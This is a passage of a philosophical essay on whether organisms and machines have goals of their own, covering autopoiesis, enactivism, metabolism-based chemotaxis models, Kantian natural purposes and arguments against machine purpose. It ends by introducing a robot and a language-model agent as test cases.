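The tremor does not stop the person from being an agent in other ways, such as reaching for a cup, because the full definition makes a system an agent only with respect to a particular interaction. The system must be a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network, enables another, and would run down in isolation. The system must also modulate the interaction in a way that helps maintain some of those processes.

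The tremor is a less clear example than the table suggests, because it arguably fails the asymmetry condition too. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent acts as a whole and is not driven to act by an isolated mechanism inside it, whereas the tremor is caused by a faulty circuit in the brain.

This matters for bacteria because the machinery that steers *Escherichia coli* is also fairly self-contained. On the traditional view, the cell's metabolism builds the receptors and the filaments but does not affect how they work from moment to moment. The bacterium in the table differs because its metabolism affects its swimming. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues add that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the system like an external constraint. If so, the *E. coli* of the traditional view, which swims towards sugar whether or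 not it needs any, may not be an agent when it swims.

Virenque and Mossio's formulation is less demanding. They count a system as an agent if its own organisation enables it to interact with its environment and the interaction helps to maintain that organisation. The textbook *E. coli* meets this condition, as do a plant that grows towards light and a rabbit that looks for food. Virenque and Mossio reserve the term "adaptive agency" for systems that can also change how they interact when conditions change, and think that all living things have it. Their minimal formulation requires only that swimming serve the bacterium's needs, whereas the stricter reading of Barandiaran and colleagues' account also requires that those needs influence the swimming.

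### Bacteria that steer by their metabolism

In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores some that it can. Most researchers concluded that its steering did not depend on its metabolism. Later experiments on other species, especially *Azospirillum brasilense*, gave a different result. If experimenters stop this bacterium from metabolising an attractive chemical, it loses its attraction to that chemical but not to others. There is now some evidence that metabolism affects steering in *E. coli* too.

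In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated the simplest bacterium they could think of that steers in this way. Its metabolism is a single reaction, in which a catalyst uses an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself. The catalyst also decays, so it disappears if supplies run out. The bacterium runs and tumbles as *E. coli* does, but it has no sensors. Instead, the more catalyst it contains, the more often it tumbles. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles on the spot, while a hungry one wanders until it finds food.

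In each run, Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square and let them move:

- With food concentrated in one place, the bacteria gathered there.
- With a second kind of food available everywhere, they mostly stayed where they were.
- With different foods in two corners, they gathered in both. When the experimenters added a chemical that made one food useless, the bacteria left that corner and stayed in the other.
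- With food everywhere and a poison in one area, they moved away from the poison.
- With a food that they could use only after picking up another substance elsewhere, only those that had picked up the substance were attracted to the food.
- With two ingredients and a poison spread unevenly over the square, they gathered where the combination allowed their metabolism to work well enough, and not where either ingredient was most plentiful.

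These bacteria respond to what they need, which depends on their present state and their history. In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo argue that steering by metabolism lets an organism evaluate a new situation on the spot, such as a chemical its ancestors never met. Selection could not have prepared the bacterium for that chemical, so the example supports the claim that a present organisation can provide a standard independently of evolutionary history. But steering by metabolism is not always the better strategy. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, found that simple versions of it sometimes fail to prolong survival, as does steering by the environment alone.

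Egbert and colleagues present their simulation as a proof of concept, not a model of the mechanism in any real species. They also point out that the catalyst does not strictly need to make more of itself. A simpler reaction would produce much of the same behaviour, as long as the surroundings affected the level of some chemical and that chemical affected tumbling. One therefore cannot tell from a system's movements alone whether it is steering in order to maintain itself. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde would agree, since they think one has to examine a system's organisation to find out whether it is an agent.

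### Calculating a norm

Di Paolo's definition applies when a system is "close enough" to the boundary of viability, but he does not say how close. Barandiaran and Egbert also noticed that researchers who modelled adaptive behaviour usually chose the boundary themselves. They wanted a model in which the boundary followed from the metabolism.

Their model cell contains an amount [A] of self-producing chemicals and has access to an amount [F] of food. The amount of A changes according to this equation:

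d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

The middle term is the reaction that turns food into more A. The first term is the same reaction in reverse, and the last is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b at 0.45 and the other two constants at 1. If [F] stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with more than about 1.76 of A settles at 7.57, while a cell that starts with less dies as its A declines to zero. If [F] stays below about 1.1, every cell dies, however much A it starts with.

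A cell is in the viable region if it would survive with its food supply unchanged. It is in the precarious region if it is alive but will die unless its food supply increases. It is in the terminal region if no increase can save it, because food can enter a cell only so fast. For every point in the precarious region, one can calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell. Barandiaran and Egbert call these values the normative field. A cell with plenty of A but little food has time, so it needs only a slow increase, while a cell that is short of both needs a rapid one. They count behaviour as following the norm if it tends to change the food supply in the direction the field specifies.

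Barandiaran and Egbert then put cells in a food gradient and let them run and tumble. One cell swam the wrong way at first, then turned towards the food but died before it could get enough. Another swam away from the food twice and survived. The field lets us describe the first cell as following the norm when it died and the second as surviving despite breaking it, which an all-or-nothing norm does not.

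The cells in Barandiaran and Egbert's model respond only to food, not to their own level of A. They follow the norm because more food is always good for them, and would swim the same way if it were not. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore call them blind to their own norms. They also acknowledge that the model does not capture full agency, and they call a norm "virtual", meaning that it describes what would happen to a cell under various conditions and what would save it, but does not affect the cell's behaviour.

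The boundary between viable and precarious states follows from the model's equation, so nobody has to choose it. But the equation doesn't show that the cell ought to stay on the viable side, since zero is a stable state just as 7.57 is. One could equally well calculate the smallest drop in food that would kill a healthy cell, and draw a field of arrows pointing towards death. The mathematics gives no reason to treat one field as a norm and not the other.

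Barandiaran and Egbert answer this with an argument they take from Kant. David Hume had denied that one can infer what ought to be from what is. They reply that a norm comes from the conditions that make a thing possible. For instance, communication would be impossible if everybody lied all the time, so people who communicate ought to be truthful. By the same reasoning, a cell at zero no longer exists, so only survival can be a norm for it. This explains why death is a strange candidate for a cell's goal. But people usually have some reason to communicate, and the norm of truthfulness depends on that reason. Saying that a cell has a similar stake in existing assumes that its existence is good for it, which the argument was supposed to support.

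### Goals other than survival

Even if survival is a goal, organisms seem to have others. Rama argues that self-maintenance cannot explain the goals of development. Physiology maintains an existing organisation, whereas development is a regulated change towards one the organism does not yet have. In the 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. Reaching the usual result by an unusual route is the kind of pattern that leads biologists to talk about goals.

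An autonomy theorist could reply that an embryo has to develop to survive. This is true of a chick, which would starve when the yolk ran out, but not of every change of form. Most salamanders lose their gills and move onto land, but one species, the axolotl, normally keeps its gills and stays in the water. Salamanders can survive either way, so the need to survive cannot explain why a particular animal takes one course. Rama, however, takes for granted that development has goals. A critic who thinks that genes and natural selection explain the pattern would not need to add a new goal to the theory.

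Reproduction is a harder case. The philosopher Laura Nuño de la Rosa, whom Rama quotes, says that its goals are "irreducible" to those of self-generation and self-maintenance. A female octopus guards her eggs for weeks or months without eating, and dies around the time they hatch. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno account for the function of sperm by treating parent and offspring as one larger system, and the same approach would give her behaviour a function. But the goal would then belong to the larger system. The theory was meant to explain how an individual organism has a goal of its own, which is to maintain itself, and guarding the eggs works against that goal.

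The problem is more obvious in human beings. A hunger striker refuses food to win a political concession, and a father runs into a burning house to save his child. If survival is the standard for success, the striker fails every time she refuses a meal, although by her own standard she is succeeding. Virenque and Mossio see two main ways to resolve this difficulty. One is to accept that some purposes do not depend on self-maintenance. The other is to show that all purposeful behaviour does, in the end, maintain some self-determining system, even if that system is not the living body.

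### Habits that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama take the second option. They argue that an animal's behaviour can form a self-maintaining organisation of its own. Exercising a habit strengthens the neural connections and muscles that support it, which makes the habit more likely to recur. They compare this to water deepening the riverbed that carries it, although the comparison is awkward because the theory denies that the water cycle has goals. They concede that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. Only a large web of interdependent habits amounts to an identity, and the web's overall goal is to maintain itself.

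More specific goals come below this one. Barandiaran and Rama define such a goal as a temporary constraint that shapes how behaviour unfolds and that changes when the agent achieves it. They reject the more obvious definition of goals as attractors, states towards which a system tends from many starting points, for two reasons. Whatever state an animal ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die. People also stop pursuing a goal once they have reached it.

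Their example is a man at a party who wants ginger ale in his favourite kind of glass. He looks in the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop, and finally finds the drink in a café. Each search is a means to getting the drink, which is a means to enjoying the party, and so on up to maintaining his whole way of life. Barandiaran and Rama set out what behaviour must be like to count as goal-directed:

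1. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. A man who finds a €50 note on a walk was not walking in order to find it.
2. The agent must be able to adjust to disturbances, or switch to another method if something blocks the way.
3. The way the behaviour ends must make a difference. After succeeding, the agent moves on to something that fits its other goals. After failing, it tries again, tries something else or gives up, and giving up affects what it does next.

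A machine that stops when its task is complete, or endlessly repeats a failed movement, does not meet the last requirement. A human infant meets it even when it makes a mistake. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A and then, in full view, hides it in place B, infants of 8 to 12 months will often still reach for A. This mistake does not threaten the infant's survival, and Barandiaran and Rama explain it as a failure to coordinate the habit of reaching for A with the goal of finding the toy.

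This is a more believable account of everyday behaviour than one that traces every action to survival. It also fits the case of the hunger striker, since eating might damage the commitments around which she has organised her life. But it doesn't explain the father who dies in the fire, because his habits die with him. Barandiaran and Rama treat consistency with an agent's identity as a sign of purpose, so they could say that the rescue is consistent with who he is. But an action can be consistent with an identity and still end it. The original argument concluded that a system's goal is its own conditions of existence, so it doesn't support a goal that destroys them.

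Loosening the tie to survival therefore weakens the argument. Death is a definite event, and biologists can often say what an organism needs to avoid it, but a web of habits has no such clear boundary. If someone emigrates, changes career and loses their religion, the theory gives no obvious way to decide whether their web of habits has adapted or been replaced by another. The theory also risks endorsing the wrong goals. An addiction can reorganise a person's habits until most of them support it, and by the standard of self-maintenance, recovery would then be a threat.

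The case for the bacterium rests on metabolism, so none of this affects it. But Barandiaran and Rama describe the link between metabolism and habits as an analogy, so they would need separate evidence that habits maintain one another in the way that a cell's constraints do. Extending the argument to habits also makes it harder to restrict purpose to living things, since the idea of a self-maintaining habit doesn't require a body made of cells. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had already accepted in principle that life is enough for agency but not necessary for it, and some researchers have tried to build robots on that basis.

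### Separating agency from goal-directedness

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that much of the confusion arises because writers use "agency" for several different things. They distinguish four:

- Autonomy is a system's capacity to regenerate the constraints that make it up, while it takes in matter from outside.
- Goal-directedness is activity that tends to keep the system viable.
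- Agency is a system's capacity to change how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen, where this anticipation comes from its own organisation.
- Open-endedness is a system's capacity to rebuild what it can detect and do, and even the norms that define its future viability.

To work out how these are related, López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of the relations by which a cell makes and assembles its own parts. They remove chosen relations and compare the simpler organisations that result. Some of these organisations contain others, but some pairs cannot be ranked because each has a relation the other lacks. The result is a partial order, which they distinguish from a sequence of evolutionary stages.

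López-Díaz and Gershenson criticise Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde for identifying agency with robust goal-directedness. They argue that this test would count too many things as agents, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats also persist or return to a stable state. This is not entirely fair, because Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde also require a network of processes that sustain one another, which rules out the thermostat. A flame is harder to exclude if Bickhard is right that it maintains itself. Whether it is an agent would then depend on whether it modulates its interaction with the air. Requiring anticipation is a stricter test and separates agency from mere persistence more clearly.

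The distinctions also change what an objection like Rama's would prove. If metamorphosis does not serve a tadpole's current organisation, that counts against explaining all the tadpole's goals by present self-maintenance, but not against its autonomy. Open-endedness might accommodate such goals, since an organism that can rebuild its norms need not have all of them fixed by its present organisation. But self-production was supposed to explain why a norm belongs to the system rather than to an observer or designer. If a system can replace its norms with ones that no longer serve its survival, the theory needs another explanation of why the new norms belong to the system.

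## Whether the purpose is in the system or in the description

Maturana and Varela originally thought that the idea of autopoiesis allowed them to do without purposes. They held that an organism produces itself without having self-production, or anything else, as a goal. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, Maturana and Varela (1980) argued that understanding how a living thing is organised does not require the notion of purpose, even in the cautious form that Pittendrigh called teleonomy. They regarded teleonomy as a device that people use to describe organisms. Autonomy theorists who ascribe purposes to cells therefore disagree with the founders of their approach.

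### The founders' reasons

In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana recalls that he wanted to describe living systems in a way that preserved their autonomy. He decided that any attempt to characterise them with words such as "purpose" and "function" would fail, because these words always relate a thing to something else, as a knife's purpose relates it to a user. This is a good reason to keep extrinsic purposes out of a definition of life. It has less force against intrinsic purposes, since a system's goal of continuing to exist refers only to the system itself.

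Maturana's other reason was a principle he called structural determinism. In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) explain it with his example of a tape recorder. Pressing a button starts the tape recorder, but it plays music because of the way it is built. Pressing a button on a washing machine starts a wash instead. In the same way, a sugar molecule that lands on a bacterium's receptor sets off a change, and the bacterium's structure determines which change. Maturana thought this was true of every physical system, living or not. If a system's structure and whatever disturbs it are enough to account for what it does next, explaining its behavior doesn't require a goal.

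Organisms still look as if they have goals, and Maturana attributed this to the observer. A bacterium's operation can be described as a sequence of states of its parts. An observer who sees both the bacterium and the sugar, and remembers where the bacterium started, can add that it moved in order to reach the sugar. Maturana also attributed the boundary between an organism and its environment to the observer. A bacterium's receptors affect its filaments, and the filaments move it through water that affects its receptors. The water is another link in this loop, so he concluded that a living system, in its own operation, has no inside or outside.

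The cybernetician Stafford Beer, in his preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, welcomed this as "the destruction of teleology" and compared it to David Hume's attack on causality. He illustrated the observer's role with a car. If the car is a system for getting from A to B, the water in its radiator is an input and its movement is an output. If two men instead push it to another car, start it with jump leads and run the engine hard in neutral, movement is an input and hot water is an output. The example works because a car's purpose depends on its users, which nobody disputes, so it gives little reason to think the same is true of a bacterium.

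Structural determinism is also a weaker argument against purpose than it looks. It rules out goals that interfere with the physics, but few of Maturana's opponents believe in such goals. Mossio and Bich, for example, accept that ordinary causes produce each of a cell's states, and they do not treat the goal as an additional cause. They claim that some of those ordinary causes help to maintain the system that produces them.

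His appeal to the observer has a further difficulty because observers are living systems too. Villalobos and Ward say that an observer picks a starting point in the bacterium's loop to suit her own purposes in describing it. If her purposes also exist only in a description, somebody else must have had a purpose in describing her, and so on without end. If she really has them, at least one kind of living system has purposes, and a theory of living systems should explain how.

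### Varela's change of mind

Varela changed his mind after he discovered the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), published after Varela's death, argues that Kant left biology in an unstable position, in which people must ascribe purposes to organisms but cannot know that the purposes are real. Weber and Varela believe that two later developments make it possible to go further than Kant. Research on self-organisation, including the theory of autopoiesis, explains how a material system can produce itself, which the physics of Kant's day did not. Jonas explains why such a system has a purpose.

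Jonas began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which keeps its matter, an organism stays the same organism only by continually replacing its matter. In this sense it is free of any particular matter, but it needs a supply and dies if the exchange stops. It therefore has to achieve its existence from moment to moment, and Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism is concerned for itself.

Weber and Varela derive two kinds of purpose from this: maintaining the organism's identity and giving meaning to its surroundings. Sucrose has physical properties whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. They therefore distinguish an organism's environment (the physical influences on it) from its world (what those influences mean from its point of view). Enactivists now call the second kind of purpose sense-making.

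Weber and Varela acknowledge that a biochemist can describe how a cell's metabolism and membrane produce each other without mentioning a point of view. They argue that self-production nonetheless creates one, and that people can know this because they are alive.

### Jonas's argument from experience

Kant had treated causality as a concept that the mind brings to experience. Jonas objected that people know about causes from the bodily effort of pushing against things that resist, and he thought that they know about purposes in the same way. A hungry person feels that she wants food and does not have to infer it from a theory about her behaviour. Since her hunger belongs to a living body, purpose is a real feature of at least some living things. Jonas summed up his view by saying that "life can only be known by life", since people can recognise the same striving in other creatures, down to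 a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

The argument is strong when applied to human beings. Villalobos and Ward describe autopoietic theory as strictly naturalistic, holding that natural phenomena occur without any goals. Human beings are natural phenomena, so this view implies that they have no goals either. But someone who argues that nobody has goals is presumably trying to convince others, which is itself a goal. Weber and Varela note that the argument resembles those of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, which are based on what a speaker has to take for granted in order to speak at all.

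The step from people to bacteria is much less secure. A patient under a general anaesthetic keeps metabolising and repairing tissue, but feels no concern about anything. The anaesthetic works on the patient's nervous system, and bacteria have none. So in the one case where people can compare metabolism with experience, metabolism alone does not produce experience. An enactivist could answer that an organism's concern need not be conscious. But the concern people know from their own experience is conscious, so that experience would be poor evidence for unconscious concern.

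People also seldom experience the particular goal that the theory ascribes to them. They want a drink, or to see a friend, and sometimes they want to die. Few want to maintain their organisation. Jonas himself denied that survival was an adequate standard for evaluating life. If permanence were all that mattered, he wrote, life should never have started. Weber and Varela quote the remark with approval, but they still have to explain which identity an organism is trying to maintain.

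The feeling of recognition is also not very reliable. A clockwork mouse that has run into a wall looks as if it is struggling, but anyone who knows about the spring discounts the impression. Trusting the same impression for the bacterium requires some other reason to think that the two differ, and self-production was supposed to supply that reason.

Weber and Varela conclude that a living, embodied mind amounts to the higher intellect that Kant imagined but denied to human beings. Such an intellect would know things directly and so could reconcile mechanism with purpose. But people digested food for thousands of generations without finding out what the pancreas does, so being alive has not given them that sort of knowledge.

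### Back to the purpose-free theory

Villalobos and Ward think Varela was wrong to leave the original theory. They claim that purposes do not follow from the circular organisation that enactivists appeal to, but they do not try to prove that organisms have no purposes.

Both sides accept the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's observation that an animal's movements respond to stimulation but also determine what stimulation it gets, so one cannot say which came first. Evan Thompson, a leading enactivist, uses this to show that an organism is more than a device for turning inputs into outputs. Villalobos and Ward reply that if the process is a circle, it has no starting point and isn't directed at anything. In the bacterium's loop, sugar affects receptors, receptors affect filaments, filaments move the cell, and the movement changes how much sugar reaches the receptors. Nothing in this sequence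 makes the sugar the target and the filaments the means.

Villalobos and Ward compare this to asking whether a moving object is approaching or receding, which depends on where one stands. Observers stand in the organism's environment, the part of the loop between its movements and its senses. Villalobos and Ward suggest that this may be why the organism's behaviour seems directed at that part.

Enactivists also emphasise that organisms are selective. A bacterium responds to sugar but ignores most of what is dissolved around it, and they take this to show that sugar matters to it. But a candle flame uses oxygen and not argon, and nobody thinks that it values oxygen. Likewise, the water in a mug of tea draws material out of the leaves but not out of the bag. Villalobos and Ward allow that circularity and selectivity might together produce a direction when neither does alone, but they want enactivists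 to explain how.

They mention Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity but leave it out of their argument. Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, does not reply to them directly, but he defends the enactive position with the same example of a candle. A burning candle goes out if someone puts a glass over it. If it tried to get out from under the glass, people would be right to call it alive. A flame needs certain conditions but does not regulate its relation to them, whereas a bacterium does. Huffermann adds that sense-making is asymmetrical because its direction comes from the organism's needs. A bacterium needs sugar to survive, but the sugar would exist without it.

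This is a good answer to the image of the circle. The links in the loop may be equivalent as causes, but only some of them would disappear if the loop stopped, and that difference does not depend on the observer's point of view. The difference is not enough to establish a goal, because oxygen would also exist without the flame, so the argument needs regulation as well. Suppose an engineer mounts the candle on a small cart, and the flame's heat drives the cart towards fresher air. The flame would now escape from the glass. Huffermann could reply that the flame did not produce the cart, whereas the bacterium produces its own filaments. The enactivist's conditions would then be dependence, regulation and self-production, and a biologist can check whether a system meets all three. Villalobos and Ward could accept that a system meets them and still ask why it has a goal.

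### Whether a whole can cause its parts

A different objection is that intrinsic purpose, as Kant defined it, would require an impossible kind of causation. In a natural purpose the parts produce the whole, and they also depend on the whole. Thomas Teufel, whose argument Cuciniello sets out in detail, thinks that nothing in nature could work like this. He relies on two assumptions that he finds both in mechanistic science and in Kant. A thing made of parts remains the same thing only while it has the same parts. And at any given moment the parts make up the whole, but the whole does not make up the parts. On this basis, he holds that a naturalistic theory of purpose would have to meet three requirements:

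1. The whole must exist before the parts that it causes.
2. The whole that does the causing must be the same as the whole that results, or nothing has caused itself.
3. Nothing may be both a cause and an effect of its own effects.

Suppose that a cell replaces a damaged patch of its membrane between Monday and Tuesday. Teufel argues that a theorist can meet any two of the requirements, but only by breaking the other one:

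| What the theorist says about the cell | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Monday's cell came first, and it is the same as Tuesday's cell | The cell produced the patch, and the patch helps to make up the cell that produced it, so the cell is an effect of its own effect |
| Monday's cell came first, but Tuesday's cell is a different whole | One collection of molecules caused another, which is ordinary mechanism |
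| The cell stayed the same and did not cause itself in a circle | Whatever produced the patch must be something other than the sum of the cell's parts, so the theory no longer explains the cell in terms of parts and wholes |

Teufel accepts that the problem might go away if there were a scientific account of how a whole can change its parts and remain strictly the same. He doesn't think anyone will find one, and he calls the existence of intrinsically purposive things in nature a myth. But his argument depends heavily on his assumption about identity, which is hard to accept in other cases. It implies that nobody is the same person after breathing out. Most people, whatever they think about purposes, need some account of how a thing can survive a change of parts.

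James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in *Biological Agency* (2025), reject the idea that a whole organism controls what happens in it. They argue that a closer look always finds particular parts in control. For example, neurons direct an animal's escape from a predator, and specific genes and subsystems govern daily rhythms and yeast cell division. They think that saying the whole system controls a process is not even "a well-formed causal statement".

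Cuciniello answers that the organisational account never treated the whole as an extra agent that acts on the parts. When its defenders say that a part depends on the whole, they mean it depends on the network of other constraints. The heart, for example, depends on the lungs for oxygen, and the lungs depend on the heart for blood. DiFrisco and Gawne concede that the organisational account may be defensible on this point. But Cuciniello also concedes something to them, because the reply implies that the parts do all the causing. All that remains of Kant's requirement is that each part owes its existence and powers to the others. This is enough for closure of constraints, but not for some biologists' claim that an organism directs its own development from above.

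Cuciniello replies to Teufel that a cell's identity lies in the relations among its constraints, not in its molecules. Many molecules have changed between Monday and Tuesday, but the membrane still holds the transporters, the transporters still let in amino acids, and so on round the circle. The relations that determined what each part could do on Monday continue on Tuesday. Organisational theorists avoid the question of what came first by choosing an interval long enough for every constraint to have acted and treating all the dependences within it as one block. Cuciniello accepts that the organism is then, in a sense, an effect of its own effects, which Teufel's third requirement prohibits. She thinks this is harmless as long as nothing in the future acts on the past.

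The answer is persuasive about change but less so about identity. Two distinct bacteria of the same strain can have the same relations among their constraints, so those relations alone cannot make Tuesday's cell the same cell that existed on Monday. Monday's cell must also have led to Tuesday's by a continuous causal process, and this requirement brings back the order in time that the block was meant to remove. DiFrisco had proposed such a condition with Mossio in 2020, calling it organisational continuity.

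### Stable organisms and changing ones

Cuciniello does not think her defence covers everything organisational theorists now say. She distinguishes two versions of their account. In the minimal model, an organism maintains a stable organisation, and any regulation serves to restore it. For instance, when someone loses a kidney, the other grows and takes over its work. In the regulative model, which Bich and others have developed more recently, regulation can also change the organisation and with it the organism's goals.

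Cuciniello concludes that the minimal model succeeds. It gives a cell a purpose without adding any new kind of cause, and it lets a biologist give compatible mechanistic and purposive explanations of the same event. For example, *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose because certain proteins have altered the activity of certain genes, and also because the switch keeps the cell viable on a different food. But the model works only because the relations among the constraints stay the same, so that there is always one self for the organism to maintain. In her view, it is really a theory of physiology, and it succeeds only by taking a very narrow view of purpose.

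The regulative model has to account for organisms whose organisation changes. Bich and Derek Skillings argue that a tadpole's goal, at every point in its development, is to maintain its present organisation, and that it is not a stage on the way to a frog. Yet during metamorphosis the tadpole's own regulatory systems dismantle its gills and tail, which defeats that goal. If its goal is instead simply to exist, metamorphosis may serve it, but the relations that made the tadpole the same whole have changed, and Cuciniello's answer to Teufel depended on those relations.

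Very early embryos are also a difficult case. Laura Nuño de la Rosa has shown that a vertebrate embryo is not an integrated whole while the fertilised egg is dividing, so it is unclear what could be maintaining itself. Bich and Skillings reply that the egg is reproducing at that stage, not yet developing, and that a developing organism exists only once the cells have formed a single system. Their view is consistent, but few embryologists would say that development starts that late.

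The most serious problem is where the regulators get their goals. A regulatory system can change the rest of the organism because it works partly independently of the processes that maintain it. But this independence also means that the present circle of constraints doesn't determine the regulatory system's goals. Organisational theorists sometimes appeal to evolution to explain them. Cuciniello asks in what sense the goals are intrinsic if natural selection set them. She suggests that organisms may help to shape the evolution of their own lineage, so that the purpose belongs to a system that lasts for many generations. She presents this as a direction for further work and considers the question far from settled.

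She gives the example of a goat born with two legs. The goat is defective if the standard is the body that selection has produced in goats, but nothing is wrong with it if the standard is viability and it manages to live. The standard of viability depends only on the individual goat, but, as with the failing heart, we have to look beyond the individual to say that anything is missing.

### Two ways of following Kant

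The dispute between Maturana and the later Varela resembles the older one between the heuristic and naturalising readings of Kant. An anatomist who asks what a gland is for may discover a hormone. On the heuristic reading, she can drop the question of purpose once she understands how the hormone works and how it evolved. On the naturalising reading, the gland really is for something, and a complete science would include that fact.

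Gambarotto and Nahas prefer the naturalising reading, and they raise a good objection to its rival. Kant thought human reason has to think of organisms in terms of purposes, so biologists who use the idea merely because it is convenient are not relying on him for anything important. Those who accept his stronger claim have to say what kind of necessity this is. It might be part of Kant's theory of the mind, which few scientists accept, or it might be a fact about human psychology. Psychologists could test the second version, but the result would be a discovery about people rather than organisms.

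The naturalising reading faces some old complaints. In *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) list the main ones as reversing time, attributing human intentions to nature, and appealing to a mysterious force. They argue, rightly, that closure of constraints involves none of these. But Villalobos and Ward raise a different objection. They accept that the circle is real and made of ordinary causes, but deny that it has a direction.

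A newer problem is that purpose may depend on the observer's choice of model. Gambarotto and Nahas discuss an argument by Cusimano and Sterner (2020), who point out that scientists can describe one system in several equally valid ways, depending on what they want to know. The system may have closure in one model and not in another. If purpose depends on closure, it would then be in the description after all. An organisational theorist can reply that leaving a dependence out of a model does not remove it from the cell. This reply is convincing for each single dependence, but less so for the claim that a particular set of them forms one closed whole, because that also depends on which structures and time scales the modeller includes.

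### Consequences for machines

If Maturana was right, purpose cannot separate organisms from machines. Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Villalobos and Ward point out that this contrast is inconsistent with the original theory. Pressing a button triggers a change in the cash machine, just as sugar triggers a change in the bacterium, and in both cases the system's own structure determines the result. On this view, a cleaning robot's desire to reach its charger is part of our description, not of the robot. One may describe the robot that way if this helps to predict what it does, which is roughly what the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends in his theory of the intentional stance.

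Maturana and Varela still distinguished autopoietic from allopoietic systems. The Encyclopaedia Autopoietica defines an allopoietic system as one whose operation results in something other than the maintenance of its own organisation. A car factory is allopoietic because it produces cars rather than factories. The distinction is about what systems produce, not about goals. Even so, Beer stresses that it depends partly on where one draws the boundary. A bacterium modified to make insulin is autopoietic when considered alone, but one can treat it as an allopoietic component of the factory that sells the insulin.

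Purpose can belong to the description of a system without being arbitrary. Kant thought that people must judge a tree, but not a watch, to be a natural purpose. On this view, observers draw the line between organisms and machines, but they cannot draw it wherever they like.

Weber and Varela held that a machine could have a purpose only if it produced itself and its existence were at stake for it. Jonas denied that the machines of cybernetics met this standard, but his argument from experience helps little with unfamiliar cases. A robot with an expressive face might seem to be struggling even if nothing were at stake for it, and a chemical system that produced itself might seem inert. Huffermann relies instead on the enactive conditions for agency, and holds that an agent need not, in principle, be a biological individual.

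On Cuciniello's minimal model, a machine would have a purpose if its constraints produced and maintained one another, whatever it was made of. That purpose would be only its own upkeep, so any cleaning or driving it did would still be for its owner. On the regulative model, if an organism's goals can count as its own even though natural selection set them, a machine's goals could be its own even though an engineer set them. Disqualifying the machine's goals because they came from outside would be awkward, since it would disqualify the tadpole's too.

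## Why engineered systems are said to have no goals of their own, and the objections

Almost everyone agrees that a thermostat has no goal of its own, but people give different reasons: a designer chose its goal, it does nothing to preserve itself, it didn't make its parts, its parts would last without it, and it has nothing to lose. Writers on autonomy often offer several of these reasons together as if they were a single argument, but only some of them could apply to a given machine.

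### Five arguments against machine purposes

In the late 1940s the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that responds to a disturbance by trying its 390,625 internal settings one after another until it is stable again. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, quotes a remark that a living thing doing this would be trying to survive, whereas the homeostat does it only because "that is what Ashby wanted of it". Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this argument from design origin to software. He cites an encyclopaedia's definition of a software agent as a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, and concludes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, hold that when a machine seems to be an agent, the agency belongs to the people who made it.

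Hans Jonas made a different point, accusing the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but it serves the purpose of the navy that fired it, and it succeeds by blowing itself up. Mossio and Bich credit Jonas with the idea that an organism's goal is its own existence, while an artefact's goal is something else. This distinction does not depend on who chose the goal, since a designer could build a machine to preserve itself.

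Another argument is that a machine's parts do not depend on the whole. Mossio and Bich observe that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the computer apart. Nicholson adds that a machine's parts exist before the machine does and keep their properties outside it, whereas an organism shapes its own parts. He gives the example of newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which have larger cells. Their kidney duct is still the normal size, but only one to three cells encircle it instead of the usual three to five. By contrast, building a chimney from the usual number of oversized bricks would make it larger than usual.

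Mossio and Bich rely mainly on the argument that a machine does not make its own constraints. The metal strip in an old thermostat controls the heating, but the heating does not make or repair the strip. Jaeger says much the same of computers, since a program does not produce the processor that runs it, whereas the enzymes that read a cell's genes are themselves products of reading those genes.

Finally, a machine has nothing at stake. Nicholson points out that a thermostat still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism that stops working falls apart. Jaeger, following Jonas, says that an algorithm uses no energy to persist, and that people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues infer that true internal motivation can arise only from precariousness, the condition of a system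 whose parts would decay if the system stopped maintaining them.

### A thermostat, a robot and a language-model agent

All five arguments apply to the thermostat, so it cannot show which of them matters. Two other machines are more useful.

Suppose a warehouse robot picks orders with a plastic arm and carries a 3D printer. When a joint in the arm wears out, the printer makes a new one. When the printer's nozzle wears out, the arm fits a spare that the printer made earlier. People supply the plastic, electricity, motors and computer chips.

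A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to do a task in many steps. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a company has adjusted by training on text. If a user tells the agent to fix a fault in a payroll program, it reads the code, changes it, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail.

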